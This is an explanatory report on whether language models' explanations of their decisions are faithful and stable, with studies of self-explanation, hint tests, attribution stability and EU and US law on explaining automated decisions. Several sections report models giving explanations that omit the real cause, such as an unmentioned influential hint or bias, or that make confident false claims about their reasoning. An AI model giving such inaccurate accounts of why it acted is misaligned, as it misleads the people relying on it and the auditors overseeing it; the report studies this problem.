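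Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on topics such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. The cases in a pair usually differed in one or two features. Five other language models acted as observers, and every tested model's explanations improved their predictions, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Yet in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation.

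Inconsistent answers explain only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% achieved with its explanations.

A gain doesn't show that the model was reporting on itself, because any sensible reason for the same answer might help. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer:

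| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that other models lack. But the difference is small, since the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the benefit apparently comes from reasons that any competent model could give for the answer.

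Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such self-knowledge. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. They tested trained yes-or-no predictions rather than written explanations, so both findings can be right.

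Explanations helped people less than they helped the language models that acted as observers. In Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. On the same task, strong language models improved by about 15 percentage points and weak ones by about 30. GPT-4 is an old model, but the result is still a warning to a bank that plans to send these accounts to customers, who may become much more confident that they understand the decision without understanding it much better.

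### Good predictions with a missing cause

An explanation can improve predictions and still omit the factor an auditor is looking for. Suppose a loan model decides mainly on income and debt, but also approves members of one religion 3.7 percentage points more often. An explanation that correctly describes the roles of income and debt will let an observer predict most decisions. Even if every pair of applications in the test differed in religion, omitting religion would lead to only about 37 more wrong predictions per 1,000. If few pairs differed in religion, the omission would barely affect the observer's accuracy.

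Mayne and colleagues checked which features were associated with misleading explanations. In the income task, changes to education and occupation raised the rate of misleading explanations, while changes to sex, race and age did not. They conclude that the models mainly had trouble describing the factors most relevant to the task, rather than hiding social bias. That may be true, but an explanation will rarely mislead an observer about a factor that rarely changes the answer, whether or not it mentions that factor.

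An auditor who suspects that a particular factor affects the decisions should therefore vary it and compare the decisions, because the result would not depend on the model's own account. At the earlier price of 1.84 cents per call, testing 2,500 pairs (5,000 calls) would cost $92.

### Training models to report their reasons

Hase and Potts trained models to write reasoning that lets a second model predict their answers to related inputs. When the reasoning failed this test, the model rewrote it, for example by adding that a cue had changed the answer, and training then favoured the rewritten version. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes a similar reward for explanations.

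The training raised the G-mean for planted cues by about 35 points on GPT-OSS-120B, including on kinds of cue not used in training. It improved prediction on ordinary related questions by only 2 points, and the gain on planted cues did not extend to cues that point away from an answer. A model can evidently learn to report its use of hints without becoming much better at explaining its other decisions, so a provider's high score on a hint test should not reassure the bank much.

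Karvonen and colleagues used more varied training data. They collected unexpected behaviour from real conversations, edited the prompts and measured how often the behaviour recurred. They then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change the models' own behaviour. The predictions improved on new conversations and on hint tests, which had not been part of the training. However, they were not clearly more accurate than those of Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the same conversation.

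Training models to write full explanations worked less well. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy at recognising when a hint had caused its answer rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but an 8-billion-parameter model did not improve. On other behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### What an API shows of the reasoning

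Customers of the leading closed models can't read the full reasoning a model writes before its answer, though it might seem a better source than an explanation written afterwards. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the thinking text its API returns is a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the original. For Claude Fable 5.2 and other recent Claude models, the API omits even the summary unless the customer asks for it.

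Asking a model to include its reasoning in its answer can trigger a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a refusal type called "reasoning_extraction", which can occur when a prompt asks for the model's reasoning verbatim or in a fixed format. One listed trigger is a "reasoning" field in structured output, which many classification prompts include. A bank using such a prompt could receive refusals instead of labels, and Anthropic charges for those refusals. Customers may still ask for a brief justification, the evidence that supports an answer, or an outline of what the model did.

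OpenAI and Google have also offered developers summaries of their closed models' reasoning since 2025. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) compared six providers in March 2026 and lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as returning raw reasoning through their APIs rather than summaries. It also lists Claude Opus 4 as doing so, but Anthropic's documentation contradicts this and is the better authority.

Young's studies found that reasoning mentioned hints at high rates in models whose full reasoning was visible. A summary could omit a hint that the full reasoning mentioned, so those rates may not hold for a bank that reads summaries. The bank can check by running the hint test on the summaries, since the test requires only the text the bank would use. Even if a summary mentions no influence of this kind, the model could still have been affected by one it never put into words.

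### Accounts that people can act on

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that self-explanations should also be judged by *actionability*, meaning whether they help people make better decisions and take useful steps. They suggest that people examine a self-explanation as an argument rather than treat it as a report of how the model reached its answer. In medicine, for instance, a model could set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

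The model's explanation works well for the bank's own staff as a guide to what to check. An employee who reads "Possible duplicate charge; customer has had no reply" knows to check the account and the inbox. If the employee finds two charges, the explanation was useful, even if the model chose the label for some other reason.

However, a customer who wants to challenge a decision needs to know what caused it. If the account cites missing documents but the decision actually depended on the customer's writing style, sending the documents won't help. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and they call actionability a complement to faithfulness, "not a substitute for it". But they also consider the usual faithfulness tests unsuitable for language models, so it is unclear how a company would know whether an account is safe to act on.

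One of their proposals avoids part of the problem. The bank could measure the effects of edits itself and use a language model only to put the results into plain words. That language model may still add or omit causes, so someone has to check the text against the measurements. The bank could also use a prediction test to compare this text with the model's own account of its decision, much as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares word scores put into sentences with self-generated reasons.

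The bank can also treat the model's account as a list of suspected causes and test each one. Karvonen and colleagues automated this process. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. An investigating model proposed the parameter names as the cause and renamed them "a" and "b", after which the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. A full investigation takes 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about $1 to $2 with Claude Opus as the investigator. For the customer's message, the bank can use the opposite wordings described earlier, such as "charged once", and count the labels. These experiments test only the causes that someone has proposed, so the bank should add its own to the model's list.

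## Do explanations stay the same when the input is slightly edited?

Suppose the bank's customer wrote "emials", and the bank explained that the message went to the complaints team because it mentioned a double charge. An employee then corrects the spelling and runs the message through the model again. The label is still "complaint", but the top-scoring word is now "answered". The bank would struggle to defend either explanation, because the customer's problem hasn't changed.

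*Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports unstable explanations at Workday, which sells personnel and finance software. Auditors objected that correcting a typo significantly changed the reasons given for risk flags. The paper gives no figures for those cases but tests the same problem on public data.

### The Workday study

The study compared six models. BERT (110 million parameters) and RoBERTa (125 million) are *encoders*, which read a whole text at once and choose a label through a small final layer. The two Qwen 2.5 models (7 and 14 billion) and two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion) are *decoders*, which generate text one token at a time. All six are open models, but the researchers used only their label probabilities, as an API customer would.

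For each model, the experiment used 200 texts from each of three datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), news items on four topics (AG News) and full-length film reviews (IMDB). Each text was edited in 18 ways, which gave 64,800 comparisons across all models. The edits swapped neighbouring characters, deleted characters, replaced words with synonyms, deleted words, shuffled nearby words, or translated the text into German and back. Apart from translation, each kind of edit was applied to 5%, 10% or 20% of the characters or words. Six kinds of edit at three levels each would make 18, so translation was probably counted three times.

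Not all of these edits are slight. The bank's message has 60 characters, so the three levels would put 3, 6 or 12 typos into its eleven words.

The researchers explained each text by leave-one-out before and after the edit, and calculated

flip rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[top(x) ≠ top(x′)]

where x′ is the edited text, top(x) is the highest-scoring word, and the bracket counts 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match.

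| Model | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 |
| RoBERTa | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 |
| Llama 8B | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 |
| Llama 70B | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 |

The average flip rate was 0.470 for encoders and 0.125 for decoders, a 73% difference. Larger decoders had even lower rates, although Qwen 14B improved on Qwen 7B almost entirely on AG News. Deleting and shuffling words caused the most flips. Deletion had rates of 0.834 for encoders and 0.198 for decoders, and shuffling had rates of 0.692 and 0.221. Synonyms and translation caused few flips, with rates of about 0.03 for encoders and 0.02 for decoders.

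The models' labels changed far less often than their explanations. BERT kept its label in 99.2% of cases and RoBERTa in nearly all, while the decoders kept theirs in 96.1% to 98.5%. BERT and RoBERTa nevertheless had the least stable explanations.

### What does a flip rate count?

Zhang and colleagues describe the flip rate as how often the most important word changes, but in their formula, top(x) is that word's *position* in the text. In the bank's message, "twice" is the fifth word. If an edit deletes "was" and "and", "twice" moves to fourth place and "nobody" to fifth. The formula would then count a flip even if "twice" remained the top word, and would miss the change if "nobody" replaced it.

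The software may compare the words themselves, in which case only the notation is imprecise. The results don't show whether it compares words or positions. If it compares words, replacing the top word with a synonym counts as a flip. The synonym edits aim to replace 5% to 20% of the words and avoid stop words such as "the", so such flips alone should push the rate well above 0.03, unless many of the replacements never happened. Comparing positions would explain the low rate, because a synonym usually takes the old word's position. It would also explain why deletion and shuffling caused so many flips, but not why the rate was low for translation into German and back, which usually changes both the words and their order.

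When several words tie for the highest score, the study picks one by a fixed rule, such as taking the leftmost. Suppose a very confident model returns a probability of 1.0000 for the bank's message whichever word is missing. Every word then scores zero, and the leftmost word, "My", becomes the top word. After a typo elsewhere in the message, "My" is the top word again, so the flip rate is zero even though the explanation contains no information.

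The two problems could combine to make decoders look stable. Deleting 5% of the words from a 200-word review removes ten words, so a word in the middle will almost certainly change position. If the software compares positions, the decoders' rate of 0.198 would be possible only if most top words were very near the start of the text, where the leftmost rule would put them. The researchers could check this by publishing how often the first word ranked highest and how often the highest scores were tied.

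Some of the edits may also have changed nothing. The formula for the number of words to edit rounds down, so at the 5% level a text with fewer than 20 words has none edited, unless the software enforces a minimum of one. SST-2 sentences average about 19 words. If the model is deterministic, an unedited text can't produce a flip, so including such texts would lower the flip rate for every model on SST-2.

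The published confidence intervals look too narrow. For BERT on IMDB, the interval runs from 0.574 to 0.607, almost exactly what 3,600 independent cases would give. But those cases come from 200 texts edited 18 times each, and if a text has two nearly equal top words, their order may flip under many of the edits. If all 18 versions of each text always gave the same result, the interval would run from about 0.52 to 0.66. The correct width is between these extremes, and the researchers could estimate it by resampling whole texts together with all their edits.

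The gap between encoders and decoders is large enough to remain after this correction. On IMDB, even the widest possible interval for Qwen 7B would have an upper end of 0.22. Smaller differences are less certain. For Llama 70B on AG News, the published interval is 0.026 to 0.037, but the widest possible one is roughly 0.01 to 0.06.

### What the study's controls rule out

An explanation might change because the label changed, so Zhang and colleagues recalculated the flip rate using only cases where the label stayed the same. The rates barely changed for encoders, at 0.471 and 0.465, and fell slightly for decoders, to between 0.075 and 0.133. Label changes therefore don't explain the gap between encoders and decoders. Confidence might still explain it, because a model can keep its label while its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60, and one whose probability stays at 1.0000 can still produce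 ties.

RoBERTa's near-perfect label consistency is odd, given that some texts had lost a fifth of their characters. Even realistic typos lowered accuracy on science questions by an average of 2.3 percentage points in *perturber* (2026), which presents a service for editing texts automatically. A classifier whose final layer was not trained for the task could give every text the same label. It would then be perfectly consistent, but its word scores might be little more than noise. The tables in the RoBERTa study don't include the models' accuracy, which would show whether the encoders were working properly.

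The second control compares the five highest-scoring words instead of one, using *Jaccard similarity*, the number of words on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The encoders averaged 0.61, or nearly four of five words shared, and Llama 70B averaged 0.894, or nearly all five. If the measure matches words rather than positions, this is good evidence that shifted positions don't fully explain the gap. Ties might still explain it, because a fixed tie-breaking rule would pick much the same five words from two texts in which every word scores zero.

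The third control replaced leave-one-out with LIME in 180 cases, all using BERT on SST-2. The flip rate was 0.744 with LIME and 0.589 with leave-one-out on the same cases. BERT's explanations are therefore unstable under both methods, but the control did not test whether decoders would stay stable under LIME. Some of LIME's flips may come from its random choice of variants, since *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) found that LIME's explanations vary even when the text stays the same.

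Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of architecture from that of size. The smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as the larger encoder, so a much larger encoder might do equally well. They also warn that a model can be "stably misleading", meaning that its explanations can be wrong in the same way every time. A company should settle the questions about the measure before using these rates to justify paying for a larger model.

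### Other measures and other explainers

Whether an explanation counts as stable can depend on the choice of similarity measure. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who writes "I vomit a lot". After "vomit" was changed to "puked" and one "lot" to "lots", "puked" ranked third in LIME's explanation, as "vomit" had before. The similarity between the two explanations ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, depending on the measure.

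They then searched for word replacements that kept a text's meaning and label but changed its LIME explanation. When a Jaccard similarity of 50% or less counted as a change, the search succeeded for 98% of descriptions of medical symptoms. Success fell to 8% when the measure gave credit for synonyms, so most of the apparent instability came from treating synonyms such as "vomit" and "puked" as unrelated words. With a measure that puts most weight on the explanation's top-ranked words, the search succeeded for 24% with or without that credit, so some of the instability was real.

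Crediting synonyms is also risky. Burger and colleagues measure synonymy with word embeddings, which can assign some similarity even to unrelated words like "good" and "frog". "Once" and "twice" also appear in similar contexts, so the bank could miss the change it cares about. For short messages, it's safer for staff to decide which phrases mean the same thing.

Which model has the most stable explanations can also depend on the explanation method. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared the image regions that explained each decision before and after further training. InceptionV3 was the most stable under one method, with an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699 for DenseNet201, but DenseNet201 was the most stable under another, with 0.690 against 0.643. These methods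 need gradients, and the study changed the models rather than the inputs, so the figures don't carry over to text. But the Workday comparison tested its decoders with only one explanation method, so its results may also depend on that choice.

When a prompt is paraphrased, the highest-scoring parts of an explanation may change less than the rest of the ranking. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tested this with RISE, an attribution method designed to avoid crediting redundant text. After paraphrasing, the overlap among the five highest-scoring parts was 0.86, but the correlation between the full rankings was 0.69. This is a reason for the bank to name a few important phrases instead of ranking every word.

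The problem of matching words can affect other measures too. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stability score that averages the cosine similarity between the SHAP vectors of texts with the same label. If the vectors' entries line up by position, the score compares the fifth word of one text with the fifth word of another. Two complaints could then get a low score because their writers put the grievance in different places, even if the model treated both the same way.

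Researchers also use "stability" to describe the decision rather than the explanation. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), an explanation is stable if the model's prediction from the selected features alone stays the same when a few other features are added back. The "soft" version measures how often this happens. The bank can estimate that rate by sending "charged twice" alone, then repeatedly sending it with other words from the message added at random. A high rate would support the claim that the phrase was enough for the label, but would not show whether the explanation stays the same after a typo.

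### When the reason really has changed

A faithful explanation should change if an edit to the input changes the model's reasoning, and an unchanged label is weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same, as Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. With two labels, even a model that chose labels at random would give the same answer half the time. A company that sees an explanation change therefore can't assume that the explainer is at fault.

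Researchers tested this on a model that showed which words it used for each decision. One part selected about 20% of the words in a film review, and another chose the label from those words alone. The researchers then searched for synonym replacements that kept the label but changed the selection as much as possible. When they could replace 10% of the words, 31.8% of the reviews ended up with a selection that shared no words with the original, even counting synonyms as the same word. When they could replace 20%, the figure was 50.5%. These are worst cases that the search was designed to find, but they prove that a model can give two nearly identical texts the same label while relying on entirely different words in each.

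Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to measure how much of the instability comes from the model and how much from the explainer. They added random noise to either the model's input or its output probabilities, then explained the decisions with LIME and two Shapley methods. Noise in the input changed the word rankings, while noise in the probabilities hardly did, so they concluded that the model was the main source of instability. The result for the probabilities may partly be due to how the noise was added. The rankings held even when the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the full range of a probability, which would be surprising if each variant of the input had received different noise. If all the variants received the same noise, every probability would shift by the same amount and the order of the words could not change.

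Leave-one-out allows a simpler argument. It makes no random choices, so if the API's answers are repeatable, its scores can change only when the model's answers change. What remains is to find out whether those answers changed in a way that matters. The bank's two phrases show the difference, with invented results for two corrected typos:

| Phrases kept | Original message | After correction A | After correction B |
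|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| "charged twice" only | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| "nobody has answered" only | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Top phrase by leave-one-out | "charged twice" (tied, leftmost) | "nobody has answered" | "charged twice" |

Correction A counts as a flip even though the model behaves almost the same way and either phrase is still enough for the label. Correction B makes the bank's explanation false, because "nobody has answered" is no longer enough by itself, yet it doesn't count as a flip. The bank should therefore test whether its claim is still true after the edit, which takes four calls per version of the message when the API returns probabilities. It should also ignore rank changes smaller than the noise floor.

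*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) similarly measures how much an explanation changes relative to the change in the model's behaviour. Its measure can use the model's internal representations, which an API customer can't see, but the bank can compare changes in the explanation with changes in the returned probabilities. This comparison has to include the probabilities for shortened versions of the message, since the full message's probability was 0.92 throughout the table.

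If the model's behaviour has changed, as it did after correction B, the bank has learned something about its classifier. *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty* (2024) argues that an explanation's lack of robustness can be a sign of an unstable model. In that case, a smoother explainer would only hide the instability. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can unexpectedly change a language model's output, so the bank can't assume that a small edit is harmless.

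The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether the answer should change. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) graded edits to exam-style questions from 0, for a paraphrase, to 3, for a change that clearly supports a different answer. The distance between the embeddings of the old and new question had almost no correlation with a human annotator's grades (−0.10). Grades from Gemini 3 Flash, which received the question, the reasoning and the grading rules, had a correlation of 0.89 with the annotator's. Le and colleagues also graded an existing set of edits to models' written reasoning and found that more than half were too weak to justify expecting a new answer.

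Le and colleagues use the grades to separate two kinds of consistency. A model is *robust* if it keeps its answer after a weak edit and *responsive* if it changes its answer after a strong one. The bank can apply the same distinction to explanations, but it has to grade edits by how they affect the reasons. Changing "charged twice" to "billed twice" should affect neither the label nor the explanation. Changing it to "charged once" should not affect the label, because nobody has answered the emails, but the explanation should stop citing a double charge.

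If a test used only harmless edits, explanations that never change would score well, such as those from the program that always highlights the longest word. Edits that resolve one grievance would reveal the problem, because the program would still highlight "answered" after the customer's complaint was changed to "you answered my emails". Adding irrelevant text is another useful edit. *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* tested seven attribution methods on inputs padded with irrelevant material and found that all of them gave that material noticeable weight, and more in longer inputs. If the bank adds a sentence about the weather to a customer's letter, the explanation should give that sentence no more weight than its effect on the model's answers justifies.

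## What does the law ask of an explanation, and can its recipient check it?

Companies often cite legal duties as their reason for testing explanations, usually under the EU's AI Act, the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) or US credit law. Lawmakers wrote these rules for decisions with serious consequences, so a bank that uses a language model only to route a customer's message to its complaints team probably owes the customer no explanation under any of them. It may well owe one if the model helps decide who gets a loan.

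### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists such systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The *provider* develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and the *deployer* uses it. A bank that builds its own loan system on a model behind an API would probably be both.

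Article 13 covers what providers must tell deployers (the European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the text as amended up to July 2026). The provider must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, tested accuracy and known risks. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's ability "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output".

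This mainly requires documentation. A provider whose system has no explanation feature seems to have nothing to describe under that item, though it still has a general duty to make the output interpretable. The instructions must also be correct, so a provider that advertises an explanation feature has a legal reason to check that it works as described. *Recital 72*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, goes further: deployers should be able to understand how the system works. But a recital only helps interpret the articles and creates no duty of its own.

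According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person affected by a decision has the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure, and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, as long as they based it on the system's output.

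For a refused loan, the bank might say that the model rated the application as risky, that an employee followed the rating, and that the main elements were irregular income and an existing debt. Article 86 doesn't say whether the bank must also explain how the model arrived at its rating. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) argues for a demanding reading, in which the explanation should reveal possible breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. BEUC also asks the EU to issue guidelines saying so, which suggests that the text alone doesn't settle the matter.

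The two articles have different start dates. Article 13 was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the Act and has formally applied since August 2026.

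However, the Omnibus also postponed Article 6, the article that defines high-risk systems. While the amendments were still a proposal, the Council of the European Union pointed out that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. So in December 2026, a refused applicant has a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, but no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

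Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank that launches its loan system in mid-2027 might therefore not have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation for years. The exemption may end sooner for a system built on an API, because the model's provider will eventually retire the model, and replacing it could count as a significant change.

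### Must explanations be "consistent and auditable"?

Zhang and colleagues, whose Workday experiment measured how often small edits change an explanation, write that the Act requires high-risk systems to give explanations that are "consistent and auditable". They cite the Act as a whole, and neither word appears in Article 13 or Article 86. The nearest requirements in Article 13 are that providers report the robustness of the system's performance and, where relevant, help deployers collect and interpret its logs, but neither requirement is about explanations.

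The paper bases its advice on this claim. It suggests that explanations which change in nearly half of cases may fail the Act's consistency requirements, and it recommends a 70-billion-parameter model for audit and compliance work. It estimates that explanations from that model cost 636 times as much as BERT's. Neither article supports choosing a model for the consistency of its explanations.

Unstable explanations could still cause a company legal trouble. If a bank gave an applicant one reason, then a different one after correcting a typo, the applicant could argue that neither was "meaningful". But a stable explanation can be false, and an applicant given a false reason would have at least as strong a complaint.

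### The GDPR

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system. Before the Court of Justice ruled on the point, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, reported that one of the Court's Advocates General had interpreted the phrase to cover both the method of calculation and the reasons for a particular result.

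In February 2025, the Court confirmed a right to an explanation of the individual decision in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A woman had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The company that made the assessment refused to give her the details, partly by citing trade secrets. BEUC reports that the Court required the company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles" it had used to obtain the actual result.

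The Court also said that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A bank can check this kind of counterfactual by querying the model. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

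The ruling requires a usable reason that is true of the actual decision, which is fairly close to requiring faithfulness, but it doesn't require an account of the model's internal computation. The word "principles" is still hard to apply to a language model, since nobody can list the principles by which it turned an application into a rating. The bank can say what it asked the model to do, what information it supplied, and which changes would have altered the answer. Courts have not yet decided whether that is enough.

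The GDPR right applies when a decision is fully automated and has legal or similarly significant effects. Under the Court's broad reading, a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person used the system's output, but it applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right. BEUC thinks the Court's standard should govern both, because both texts require "meaningful" information.

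The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package as the Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported that these changes were still being negotiated after the AI amendments had passed, so the GDPR text that the ruling interprets is still in force.

### Credit denials in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender must give the principal reasons, and an answer such as "you did not reach the qualifying score" is not enough. The regulation's official commentary says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be sufficient.

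US law explicitly requires the reasons to be true, but it requires little detail and gives lenders some choice in how to find them. Under the commentary, a lender using a points-based scoring system may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either applicants who only just passed or all applicants. These comparisons are attributions with different baselines, so they can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

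A language model that reads a written application has no table of points, so the lender has to find the reasons by experiment, and the choice of method has legal consequences. Suppose an applicant mentions a recent bankruptcy and a lost job, either of which would have been enough for a refusal. Leave-one-out gives each a score near zero, so a lender that relied on it might list neither, although under the commentary no principal reason may be left out.

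In a 2022 circular on complex algorithms, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complicated to understand. In a second circular in 2023, it added that picking the closest reason from a sample form is not enough if that wasn't the actual reason. The duty comes from the law that the circulars interpret, so a lender would still have to give specific and accurate reasons if the bureau withdrew the circulars.

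Bank supervisors ask for a different kind of documentation. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to validate models they buy as well as those they build. The agencies recognised that vendors may withhold details of how a model works, and said that banks may then have to rely more on sensitivity analysis, which includes the query-based methods described earlier. Supervisors can replace such guidance without new legislation, so a bank should check which version is current before designing its tests.

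Some laws require audits that don't examine explanations. New York City's Local Law 144, which Cen and Alur use as a case study, requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools before their first use and every year after, with a public summary. The audit compares outcomes between groups, so a tool could pass it while giving every rejected applicant a false reason.

| Rule | Who receives the information | What it mainly requires | Must it be true of the model? | Status in December 2026 |
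|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The company using the system | Documentation | Instructions must be correct | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | A usable reason | Not stated | Applies, but no system yet counts as high-risk |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person affected | A usable reason | Must describe how the actual result came about | Applies |
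| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The refused applicant | A usable reason | Must name the factors actually considered | Applies |

None of these four provisions gives a test for whether an explanation is true, so an applicant who doubts the bank's honesty would have to find one elsewhere.

### Comparing decisions with explanations

An applicant has only one decision and one explanation, but a consumer group could collect thousands of each and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many the group would need.

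They treat an explanation of the decision on applicant x as a pair (R_x, g_x). R_x is a region of similar applicants, and g_x is a simple rule that is supposed to match the model's decisions inside that region. For example, the bank might say, "We refuse applicants who earn under £20,000 and pay over £900 a month in rent." The region contains everyone who fits that description, and the rule is that the model refuses them all. The *local loss* is the share of people in the region for whom the rule is wrong:

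L(x) = Pr[ g_x(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in R_x ]

where f is the model. If the bank accepted 8 of 100 such applicants, the local loss is 0.08. The auditor chooses a tolerance γ, such as 0.10, and tries to estimate the share of explanations whose local loss is at least γ.

The auditor sees n applicants drawn at random, with their decisions and explanations, and cannot submit applications of its own. Everything then depends on the *locality* λ, the share of all applicants who fall in the smallest region that the explanations use. Let ε be the larger of the two margins of error that the auditor allows, one for the tolerance γ and one for the estimated share. For any auditing method, there is a model and a set of explanations that will give it a wrong estimate at least a third of the time if

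n ≤ c₀ / [ ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε) ]

where c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. When ε is small, the number of decisions needed is roughly proportional to 1/λ.

An auditor can catch a false rule only by finding other people it applies to. If a rule applies to one applicant in a million, a group that has collected 10,000 decisions has about a 1% chance of holding even one other case it covers. Even if the bank had invented the explanation, the collected decisions would almost certainly not contradict it.

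One might hope to combine weak evidence from many regions, each with only a few cases. To rule this out, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct models for which a handful of cases from a region gives no information at all about whether the explanation is good. They also prove that auditing is feasible when regions are large. Ignoring logarithmic factors, one method needs at most about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²)

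decisions, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the two margins of error. This bound also grows with 1/λ, so locality is the main obstacle in both directions.

Regions can become extremely small when the model uses many features. To show this, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg place the data on three nested spheres of nearly equal radius in d dimensions and give the middle sphere a different label from the other two. Suppose someone explains a point on the outer sphere with a linear rule that applies inside a ball around it. Because the spheres curve, a flat boundary can separate the outer sphere from the middle one only over a tiny patch. Either the rule is wrong for at least one-sixth of the points in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 20 features, that is less than one point in a billion.

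The example is artificial, and the lower bound describes the worst case, so a particular bank's explanations may be much easier to audit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say that Anchors, a method that looks for the widest region in which a decision stays the same, can give auditable explanations for tables with few features. Their proofs cover yes-or-no decisions based on numerical features, not text. But text is unlikely to be easier to audit, because letters vary in far more ways than table rows do and two applicants seldom write nearly identical letters.

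The framework leaves out Shapley values because they don't specify a region or a rule, which also makes them even harder for an outsider to check. If the bank tells an applicant that "irregular income" scored 0.31, no decision about anyone else can contradict that score.

### Letting the auditor ask questions

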